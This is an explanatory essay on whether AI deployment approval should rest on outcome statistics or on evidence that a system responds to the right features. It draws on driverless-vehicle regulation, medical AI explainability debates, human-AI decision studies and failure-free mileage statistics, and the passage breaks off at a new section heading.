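# Outcome statistics or demonstrated understanding: what should justify deploying an AI system?

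## The approval question and the two kinds of evidence

Before an artificial intelligence (AI) system drives on public roads or reads medical scans, somebody has to approve it. That may be a government minister, a regulator, a hospital or the company that built it. Approvers draw mainly on two kinds of evidence. Outcome evidence is the measured result of using a system, such as injuries per million miles or cancers found per thousand patients. Evidence of understanding is evidence that a system's outputs depend on the features of a situation that should determine them. The two usually support the same decision, since a system that responds to the right features tends to do less harm, but they can support different ones.

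Suppose two driverless delivery vehicles, A and B, injure people at the same rate per million miles, a lower rate than that of human drivers on the same streets. When a school crossing guard steps into the road and raises a stop sign, B stops, but A brakes only if its sensors detect someone in its path. Should an approver treat the two vehicles alike?

The case for approving A is that an injury from B is as bad as an injury from A, and refusing A would leave its routes to human drivers, who hurt more people. The case against starts with why the totals are equal. If A ignores guards and still matches B, then A has met very few guards, has been lucky with them, or drives better than B somewhere else. Each explanation implies different results next year, but injuries are so rare that it is hard to tell from the total which one is right.

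### What each kind of evidence measures

Outcome evidence needs a comparison, normally a human benchmark, which is the estimated rate of harm if people did the same task in the same conditions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the common standard, "positive risk balance", which a self-driving car meets if it is safer than a human driver. Developers usually state this standard in terms of deaths. The paper recommends also counting injuries, checking whether the car puts pedestrians and other vulnerable people at greater risk, and using figures from the car's operating domain instead of a national average. An operating domain is the set of stated conditions (places, weather, users, tasks) for which an approver has cleared a system.

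Outcome evidence is valuable because it picks up failures nobody thought to test for, but only if somebody counts them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that the San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which interfered with emergency crews. Nobody has definitively shown that this interference harmed anyone, so an injury rate would leave it out, even though a delayed fire engine is plainly a safety problem.

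Evidence of understanding needs a more careful definition, because people disagree about the word. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the views into three groups. Behaviourists look for competent performance, functionalists for the right organisation of internal states, and a third group holds that symbols must connect to perception and action before they mean anything. An approver can leave that dispute open. The term as defined here makes no claim about consciousness, and it has a testable meaning with two parts:

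- If the deciding feature changes and everything else stays the same, the output changes in the right way.
- If irrelevant features change and the deciding feature stays the same, the output stays the same.

For the crossing guard, the deciding feature is the signal to stop. The guard's height, the colour of the vest and the rain are irrelevant. A vehicle that stops for anyone wearing yellow will stop for most guards, so it will do well on the first part if every test guard wears yellow. It fails the second part because it drives past a guard in orange and stops for a cyclist in a yellow jacket.

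A system can score well and still have failures of this sort. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model did so reliably, but it had learned which actors tended to appear in well or badly reviewed films, and replacing one actor's name with another often changed its classification. The name was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't make that answer right.

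Queloz and Beckmann want more than a behavioural test. They define understanding by the model's internal machinery, which must be sound for the task, be used correctly in the case at hand, and control the output. This is stricter because a system could pass every test it was given and still depend on machinery that fails on the next case. Behavioural tests also cover only the distinctions that testers chose, so B's response to crossing guards is no evidence of how it treats a fire engine.

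### What makes a distinction essential

No approver can test every difference between situations, and most differences do not matter much. An essential distinction is one that people believe must change what the system does, even if it rarely arises. A distinction is usually essential because of the law, the severity of the possible harm, or what other people rely on.

The law on crossing guards is unusually specific. California's rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 2815*, makes it an infraction to disregard the signal of a non-student guard who is officially appointed or authorised, wears the official insignia, and is protecting someone crossing near a school. These conditions are close to a ready-made list of deciding features, but they are narrower than most people would want. They exclude student guards and parents who step out with a raised hand, though a careful driver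 stops for them too.

Legal duties can apply even when breaking them might reduce harm. A US recall covered driving software that developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that such rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and so improve safety overall. They expect people would still judge the risk unreasonable, because the software automates a violation of traffic law.

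The severity of the harm a violation can cause is separate from its legal status. *Vehicle Code*, the Yolo Superior Court's schedule of infractions in California, lists a total of $321 for failing to obey a crossing guard, which is in the range of other traffic tickets, but the violation could kill a child. Koopman and Widen propose a definition of risk under which a consequence can be grave enough to override its low probability. An approver who multiplies probability by harm and adds up the results will not reach that conclusion, so this is a disagreement about what to count.

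Reliance matters because other people act on what they expect a vehicle to do. Children step off the kerb when a crossing guard raises the sign because they expect drivers to stop. Similarly, one of Koopman and Widen's suggested rules is that a vehicle should pull out of the travel lanes when a fire truck with its siren and lights on is nearby, whatever chance of a collision its software estimates. The fire crew can't see that estimate and needs the lane clear.

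Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport writes a statement of safety principles after consulting bodies that represent industry, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The principles aim to ensure that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. A vehicle must also be able to travel legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A single infraction by an approved vehicle gives the minister grounds to suspend its approval, whether or not anyone was hurt. The approval scheme was not yet in force in June 2026.

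That month the government published its draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation. The draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour. One of them covers responding safely to instructions from the emergency services and "other authorised officials", which could plausibly include a crossing guard. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because British deployments are too small to produce statistically meaningful figures soon, a fair benchmark is hard to set, and collision statistics arrive only after the approval decision. The department expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will improve road safety overall. That prediction is reasonable, but only outcome evidence can confirm it. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final statement is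 due before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

International rules mix the two kinds of evidence in a similar way. UN News (2026) reports that new UN regulations require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft global regulation by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure.

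Members of the public seem to want both good behaviour and good results. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants described good driving by what drivers do and rarely by casualty figures, and they agreed that arriving without incident is not enough if the driver broke rules on the way. They disagreed about how strictly to apply the rules. Some rural non-drivers wanted no deviation from the Highway Code, while rural drivers wanted vehicles to cross road markings when that was necessary to manoeuvre safely.

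In a survey afterwards, participants chose the single type of information they would trust most. Independent certification or audit got 35 votes, real-world safety outcomes got 16, and performance in challenging or rare scenarios got 8. The sample was not representative, and the most popular answer does not settle which evidence is better. The result does suggest that these participants cared at least as much about who checks the evidence as about what kind it is. They were also clear that government, not companies, should set the standard.

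### When conditions change after approval

Both kinds of evidence come from the past. Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The standard notation helps here. Let *x* be the situation a system faces and *y* the right response. Then *p(x)* is how often each situation arises, and *p(y | x)* is how likely each response is to be the right one in that situation. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses these terms to separate "covariate shift", where *p(x)* changes, from "concept shift", where *p(y | x)* changes. If *r(x)* is the rate of harm in situation *x*, the overall rate that an approver sees is

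R = Σ p(x) · r(x)

with the sum running over all situations. Three forms of shift matter most for approval.

**The mix of situations changes.** For example, an operator might move its vehicles from evening rounds to the school run. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the commercial example of a business that makes predictions about customers whose demographics drift over time. The system performs as before in each situation, but *R* changes because the weights have changed. A's injury rate could rise sharply on the school run while B's barely changes. An approver can recalculate the total in advance only if they know *r(x)* for each situation.

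**The meaning of a cue changes.** A city decides that a flashing amber light beside a school, which used to mean "slow down", now means "stop". Both kinds of evidence are then out of date, because A's miles and B's test results were collected under the old rule. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that coping with this kind of change, called concept shift, requires further learning, for instance from newly labelled examples. The paper reports no known method designed to counter concept shift in its own field, which is concerned with estimating how common each class is in a dataset.

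**Something new appears.** Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker in yellow directing traffic, when the training data contained too few people in yellow. They warn that the system might fail to recognise the worker as a person at all. This is an extreme change in *p(x)*, from almost zero to something larger, but recalculating the total doesn't help because nobody has measured *r(x)*. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) is a recent attempt to bound a model's error in new conditions by its error in the old ones plus a measure of the gap between them. But an approver cannot measure the gap to conditions that have not occurred yet.

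Limiting the operating domain protects against some of this. If the approval covers only evening rounds, the school run needs a new decision. The limit works only if something enforces it. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless vehicle has to recognise for itself that it has left its domain, for example when a storm breaks on a day forecast to be sunny. The limit also doesn't help with changes inside the domain, such as a city changing the meaning of a light.

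### Safe on average, safe here, and justified to the person affected

Arguments about approval often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Outcome evidence is the natural way to judge whether a system is safe on average, but totals can hide increased harm to one group. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 people die each year without automation, 200 of them pedestrians. With automation, 500 die, 400 of them pedestrians. The total falls because deaths among everyone else drop from 800 to 100.

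Using past outcomes to judge whether a system is safe for a particular patient, or on a particular street at a particular hour, requires knowing which past cases are similar. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who uses a model to diagnose a puzzling illness. She could look up its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what the disease is, which she doesn't yet know. Vehicles are an easier case, because an approver knows the place and hour in advance and can divide up the record accordingly. The UK Parliament requires vehicles to be judged by the location and circumstances of their intended travel. But each part of the divided record covers fewer miles, and the Department for Transport adds that gaps in some police forces' collision data make local comparisons with human drivers unreliable. Where there are few relevant miles, a direct test of whether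 the system can make the relevant distinction may be the only evidence available.

Whether a decision can be justified to the person affected is a separate question. If A strikes a child at a guarded crossing, its operator can truthfully tell the parents that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. But the parents will want to know why the vehicle drove through a stop signal, and a fleet average does not explain that. An explanation of the decision might answer their question, though the department left explainability out of its draft principles, saying that other parts of the regulatory system can handle it better.

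A defender of outcome evidence can still reply to the parents that approving the vehicle lowered everybody's risk beforehand, including their child's. The strength of that reply depends on whether it is true of their child. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) suggests asking how far the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it, and whether they have the relevant information about it. Its example is an automated car that minimises total harm by keeping away from large trucks and closer to small cars, so that the extra crashes fall on people with smaller, cheaper vehicles. A might do something similar to children who walk to school. If human drivers nearly always stop for guards and A never does, those children could face more danger than before even though the city as a whole faces less, and the operator could not honestly tell their parents that approving A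 lowered everybody's risk.

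## The philosophical argument over whether accuracy is enough

Philosophers have debated whether accuracy is enough mainly in medicine, where the question is whether a doctor may rely on a model nobody can explain. Most of them write about explainability, meaning people's ability to find out why a system produced a particular output. Explainability is related to evidence of understanding but distinct from it. A tester can show that an unexplained model responds to the right features by changing those features one at a time, and a model simple enough to fit on one page can still depend on the wrong ones. So an argument against requiring explanations doesn't necessarily count against asking whether a system draws the right distinctions.

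### London's case for relying on results

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for outcomes in 2019. It has four premises:

1. Medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, trial results are more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.
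3. Doctors' own judgments are opaque too. A doctor who treats someone older or sicker than the people in the trials has to go beyond the evidence, and colleagues often can't tell what she based her decision on.
4. A less accurate model misses more disease and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests.

London concludes that regulators should not make explainability a general requirement for medical AI. He writes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without firm evidence of some offsetting benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote and dispute this line in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

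The fourth premise matters only if explainable models are less accurate, and researchers disagree about that. Hatherley and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for structured data such as medical records. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites four studies that found no clear inverse relationship between explainability and accuracy. However, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen note that simple models are hard to build for text and images. Rudin has suggested that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses this rule in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars*. London could accept the rule, since it would not make any patient worse off.

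Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that models trained on hospital records could rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records were accurate, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. This made Caruana's team wary of models they could not read and correct, even when those models were more accurate.

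London replies that the prediction was right about who dies under usual care, which is the question the data could answer, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. He recommends validating a model for one specific decision and using it only for that decision. This is good advice, but somebody first has to notice that these are different questions. Reading a model's rules could reveal the problem, which a high score on the hospital records would not have done. A clinical trial could also have revealed it, though possibly only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home.

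### Testing the analogy with drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a good test of London's analogy. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, reasoning that this would prevent some of these deaths. The CAST investigators first gave patients a drug to check that it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned those for whom it worked to receive either the drug or a placebo. According to results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

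This result supports London's second premise about as strongly as a single trial can. The theory was plausible and the drugs affected the heartbeat as predicted, but the death rate more than doubled. Anyone who had accepted the mechanism in place of a trial would have approved lethal drugs.

But CAST also poses a problem for anyone who would approve a model on its test accuracy. Suppression of extra beats was a measured result, but the result patients cared about was staying alive. A diagnostic model's accuracy on labelled scans has the same weakness. Hatherley and colleagues argue against London that a more accurate diagnosis does not necessarily lead to better health. They are right about accuracy, but London had already asked for trials that compare a system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, so his position is better described as "trials are enough" than as "accuracy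 is enough".

### Carrying a result to new patients

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Philosophers who built on their work also use mechanisms to judge whether a trial's result applies to other people. Even a good trial shows only that a treatment worked in the people who took part. To expect the same result in others, a doctor needs a reason to think that they resemble the participants in the respects that made the treatment work, and the trial result alone does not identify those respects.

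A liver enzyme converts some codeine into morphine, and people whose enzyme is inactive get little pain relief. A doctor who knows this can predict, before anyone runs a second trial, that a successful trial will not reliably show how well codeine works in a population where the inactive form is common.

The same reasoning applies to the pneumonia model. Its low risk rating for asthmatic patients depends on hospitals treating them aggressively. An approver who knows this can predict that the model will fail in a hospital with too few intensive care beds, even if the patients there are identical. In the notation of the previous section, *p(x)* stays the same and *p(y | x)* changes. An approver with only the accuracy figure would learn of the failure only after patients died. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Thomas Grote similarly treats opacity as a problem if it makes it harder to ensure that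 a model generalises.

Defenders of outcome statistics can answer this objection by testing the model again. Error Statistics quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who in 2021 called for validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible" instead of explanations of individual outputs. They point out that doctors know from trials that paracetamol is safe and effective, despite competing explanations of how it works. Wide testing would catch the pneumonia failure if one of the test hospitals was short of beds. But nobody can test everywhere, and choosing which differences between hospitals to test usually relies on a belief about mechanism. After CAST, using such beliefs to choose the next test seems wiser than using them as a reason to skip it.

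### Reliability as a justification for belief

Trials justify a policy of using a system. A doctor looking at one output also wants to know whether she is justified in believing it. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only for the sake of something else. If they can get that other thing without interpreting the model, they no longer need the interpretation. Buijsman describes how Krishnan applies this to three problems:

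- **Justification.** A belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Philosophers call this view reliabilism. It asks nothing about whether the believer can explain the process.
- **Discrimination.** Auditors can find bias by comparing a system's results across groups, and engineers can reduce it with techniques that do not require an explainable model.
- **Disagreement.** When a person and a model reach different answers, it is enough for the person to know which features the model considered.

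Krishnan also doubts that describing a model's internal causes would justify its answers. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparing this to a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. This is a fair objection to explanations meant for patients. It is weaker when an approver wants to know whether a model judges film reviews by the actors' names, because the approver then needs to know what caused the model's answers. Krishnan herself says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

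Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn reliabilism into a more detailed position called computational reliabilism. They imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version, which Durán had earlier developed with Nico Formanek, comes to roughly this:

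P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results came from an unreliable system by luck)

The inequality is close to true by definition. The hard part is showing that dose-AI belongs on the left-hand side, and a test score can't do that alone, because a lucky system could have the same score. Durán and Jongsma therefore rely on four indicators of reliability:

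- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- **Track record:** the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists evaluate the system and its results.

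Buijsman illustrates what the last indicator adds with a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test, but it would still fail computational reliabilism because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

Here the position is close to asking for evidence of understanding, since an expert who rejects the face-scoring system is objecting that its outputs depend on the wrong features. But Durán and Jongsma oppose treating transparency as the foundation of trust. The usual way to explain a black box is to add a second program that describes the first, and a doctor has no more insight into the second than into the first. Durán's *Beyond transparency* describes justification through transparency as internal to the algorithm, whereas computational reliabilism looks for justification outside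 it. In the 2021 paper, however, Durán and Jongsma would add transparency to their indicators, and at one point they call it necessary though not sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that more transparency is not always necessary.

An algorithm's reliability can justify believing its result. That justified belief is necessary for acting on the result, but it does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both doctors believe the algorithm and put safety first. *Why reliabilism is not enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) also separates belief from action, arguing that high-stakes uses need a moral justification that reliability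 does not provide.

### A 95% score and an unusual patient

Queloz and Beckmann think reliability falls short even as a reason for belief. They class Krishnan among the "indifferentists", people who think it doesn't matter whether a model understands as long as its outputs are good. Against this view they offer what they call the reintroduction argument, built around the doctor with the puzzling case from the previous section:

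1. The doctor must decide how far to trust a model's diagnosis of this patient.
2. A mathematical description of the model does not help her, because the same description fits its good answers and its ludicrous ones.
3. A track record, such as 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, is too coarse. Models with that score can differ greatly in how they reach their answers.
4. She therefore needs to know about something inside the model that persists from past cases to this one.
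5. Any property that would help her is one that philosophers already use to define understanding. Examples are sensitivity to what causes the disease, success that survives changes of detail, and answers about symptoms and treatment that fit together.

By the end she is asking whether the model understands the disease, even if she never uses the word.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, 960 ordinary and 40 unusual. One model gets 912 of the ordinary cases and 38 of the unusual ones right, which is 95% of each. Another gets 950 of the ordinary cases right and every unusual one wrong. Both score 95% overall. If the doctor consults a model only when a case baffles her, and only the unusual cases do, the second model is useless to her.

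Reporting results separately for the two groups works when the groups are easy to define, but it doesn't help this doctor, who can't yet tell which past patients are similar.

The fifth step is less persuasive. A reliabilist can accept that the doctor needs to know about the process, but say she needs this to better estimate the model's reliability for cases like hers. Durán and Jongsma's list already includes robustness analysis. Whether to call the result "understanding" is then partly a question of vocabulary, and an approver would ask for much the same tests either way. If a blood test can confirm the diagnosis, the doctor can also treat the model's answer as a suggestion and order the test. She needs to trust the model on this one patient only if she can't check its answer in time.

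### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith sets a much higher standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgment is deliberation backed by ethical commitment and a sense of responsibility for its consequences. It requires distinguishing things in the world from representations of them, and the actual from the possible and the impossible, and caring about the difference because something is at stake. Smith argued that no existing approach to AI was on course to produce judgment. One of his fears was that people would give tasks that require judgment to systems that can only reckon.

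By this standard, delivery vehicle B is still only reckoning when it stops for a crossing guard, so the standard cannot help an approver choose between A and B. It is better suited to deciding which tasks no machine should be given, but an approver would need a way to tell which tasks require judgment, and Smith doesn't supply one.

Another, more basic objection is that a person will not necessarily do a task better just because it calls for judgment. People have the capacity for judgment, but they are often tired, biased or careless. On this view, the choice between a person and an AI system should depend on how likely each is to make a mistake and how serious the mistakes would be.

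That comparison depends on how much worse a grave mistake is than a minor one. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions a person makes 20 minor mistakes and 1 grave one, while a system makes 5 minor mistakes and 2 grave ones. If a grave mistake is as bad as 10 minor ones, the person's total is 30 and the system's is 25, so the system is better. If it is as bad as 20 minor ones, the totals are 40 and 45, and the person is better. Somebody has to choose that weight, because the error counts don't determine it. Smith could reasonably say that this choice requires judgment. But people could make it once, when they approve the system, without making each of the 1,000 decisions themselves.

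The error rates also have to come from comparable cases. Mayo considers whether a patient should prefer a machine that succeeds 90% of the time to a doctor who succeeds 80% of the time. She says it depends on where the rates come from, since the doctor may have treated the most difficult patients.

### The model's accuracy and the final decision

Buijsman's main argument is meant to persuade people who care only about outcomes. In high-stakes settings a model usually advises a person, who then decides. The outcome depends on that person's decision, which can be wrong even when the model is right.

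He describes an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then revise their own. They earned extra money for each correct answer. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the AI and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

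People advised by an accurate system still did not make accurate decisions. Buijsman attributes this to this stubbornness, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, adopting its answer in a random 28% of disagreements would have raised their accuracy to about 64%. Either participants tended to switch at the wrong moments, or the system was less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw, or the groups differed in some other way.

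People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time on the task and clicked less. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate system and worse with the more accurate one, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves.

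In a study of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, those using GPT-4 did 40% better on product innovation tasks than those without it, but 23% worse on business problems where the model lacked context. A short training session on using the model seems to have made them do worse on the business problems, since trained consultants' answers were 29% worse and untrained consultants' answers were 16% worse.

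These results are older, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the percentages should not be applied to systems in use today. The recruiter study still gives some reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem, because it was the better model that people stopped checking.

It is less clear that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that, in most experiments, showing people which features influenced an output made little or no difference to their performance. This also counts against Krishnan's answer to the problem of disagreement. Buijsman replies that these explanations didn't explain anything, because participants who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do next. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations to make the answer easier to check, and people relied on the system less blindly and performed better. These results are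 promising but limited, and the evidence that explanations solve the problem is weaker than the evidence that a model's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors may refuse to use an opaque system. Researchers studying "algorithm aversion" have found that people reject algorithms even when following them would improve results, and are more likely to do so when an algorithm seems opaque. Patients don't benefit from an accurate system that their doctors ignore, so always preferring accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice.

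Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite all this, there is no longer an outcome-based argument against it. His point then becomes that approvers should test the person and the model together. The medical side of the debate has largely reached the same conclusion. Babic and colleagues, whom Error Statistics also quotes, wanted regulators to ask how a system performs "in the hands of its intended users".

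None of this applies directly to a driverless vehicle, where no person acts on the system's output before it takes effect, but Buijsman's other outcome-based argument does. He argues that operators need to know why a system made a mistake in order to fix it, so a system whose errors people can diagnose should improve faster. He admits this may be partly wishful thinking, because even engineers who know the cause of an error often have few ways to fix a model beyond retraining it with more or different data.

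### What the person affected can ask for

Other arguments would hold even if opaque systems produced the best outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), whose view Buijsman summarises, bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their own interests. Before a decision, people need to know the rules well enough to pursue their goals under them, and afterwards they need to know the reasons well enough to challenge a mistake or unfair treatment. If an insurer rejects a claim and says only that its model is 95% accurate, the claimant can do neither, and doesn't know whether to send another document, correct an error or give up.

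Others reach similar conclusions from different values. Chan (2023) argues that respecting patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Lazar (2024) argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power needs a legitimate basis even when its effects are good.

A defender of outcome statistics can reply that most people would give up an explanation for a better chance of recovery. Hatherley and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss an issue. Participants were less likely to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. The right to an explanation would then be one interest among several, and it would carry more weight for a rejected insurance claim than for a scan.

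The content of the explanation also matters. Savulescu and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which would justify the action. They argue that programs that explain a black box after the fact are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. The rejected claimant could receive a reason that would justify the rejection but played no part in it, and if she disproved that reason, the model's answer might not change.

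Publishing a system's purpose, performance figures and known biases would meet part of the demand. Buijsman has proposed a scheme of this kind. People could use the information to object to the system's use in general, but the claimant couldn't learn from it what went wrong with her claim.

His compromise is to require an explanation of the final decision and not of the model. An opaque model may contribute as long as a person can give the reasons for the decision without mentioning it. He offers three examples:

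- **Sepsis.** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors decide from the test results, which they know how to interpret.
- **Breast screening.** One radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and the patient has further tests if either flags a possible cancer.
- **Insurance.** A system pays the claims it scores highly. An employee examines all the others without AI assistance, so every rejected claimant can talk to a person who knows the reasons.

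These arrangements avoid most of the trouble in the recruiter study, because nobody has the job of checking a machine that is usually right. The model still has some influence, though. If the sepsis system never suggests the correct diagnosis, the doctors may not order the test that would reveal it, and their explanation of the final decision will still sound complete. The insurance employee knows that the system declined to pay each claim on her desk, which could make her more suspicious of it. Someone still has to test whether each model picks out the right cases.

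The compromise also depends on a person having time to decide. A hospital can run a blood test before treating a patient on a model's suggestion, but a driverless vehicle approaching a crossing guard has to act on its own output within seconds. Any check on whether it responds to the guard's stop sign therefore has to happen before approval.

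## How much a good record can prove

The most obvious check before approval is to drive the vehicle with a safety driver on board and count the injuries. But even a dangerous vehicle can drive a short distance without injuring anyone. How dangerous a vehicle with a clean record could still be depends mainly on how far it has driven.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has driven *m* miles without injuring anyone, and each mile carries the same small chance λ of an injury, whatever happened on earlier miles. The chance of a clean record is (1 − λ)^m, which is very close to e^(−λm). If λ is high, the clean record was a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the one for which

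e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / m ≈ 3/m

The "rule of three" gives a 95% upper limit of three injuries per million miles after a million miles without an injury. The 95% means that a vehicle with a rate above this limit would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the vehicle has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the approver knew about the vehicle beforehand.

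*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. People driving the same distance would cause three deaths on average. If the fleet caused one death, it would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion.

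The clean record is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate precisely, or to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
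| A rate equal to human drivers', measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. Counts of that size typically vary by about 10 by chance, so a gap of 25 is only just large enough to detect reliably. If the fleet were 5% safer instead of 20%, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles.

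*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that approximation, and it makes little difference at 11 billion miles, where the expected number of deaths is large. A more serious difficulty is that the human benchmark changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that took decades to beat the old rate might still be worse than human drivers by then.

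Records of injuries and crashes are much more practical to use than records of deaths. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and its successor Waymo had passed 20 million by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Twenty million miles is enough to draw some conclusions about injuries but not about deaths.

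### Forecasting the next stretch

An approver may care more about the chance of getting through the coming year without a failure than about a limit on the failure rate. Calculating that chance requires a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated it for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the system.

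A flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, gives their result. After *n* hours without a failure, each rate λ keeps a weight proportional to e^(−λn), because high rates would probably have produced a failure by now. The chance of *t* more hours without one is the average of e^(−λt) over those weights:

P = ∫ e^(−λt) · n e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + t)

with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards. The chance of another *n* hours without a failure is therefore one half. The chance of another 10*n* hours is 1/11, or about 9%.

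This forecast is pessimistic because a flat prior gives so much weight to high failure rates. Under the general formula in the same paper, a prior that leans towards low rates can give the square roots of these figures, 71% for another *n* hours and 30% for another 10*n*. Littlewood and Strigini reply that such quibbles can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. After 1,000 hours of testing, the chance of a billion more hours without failure is one in a million under the flat prior and one in a thousand under the other.

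A short test also does little to change an observer's existing forecast. Suppose an observer wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours, but will test it for only 1,000. In the simplest version of the formula, the observer's median forecast rises by the length of the test, so it must already have been 999,000 hours before the test began.

### Why nobody certifies aircraft by testing alone

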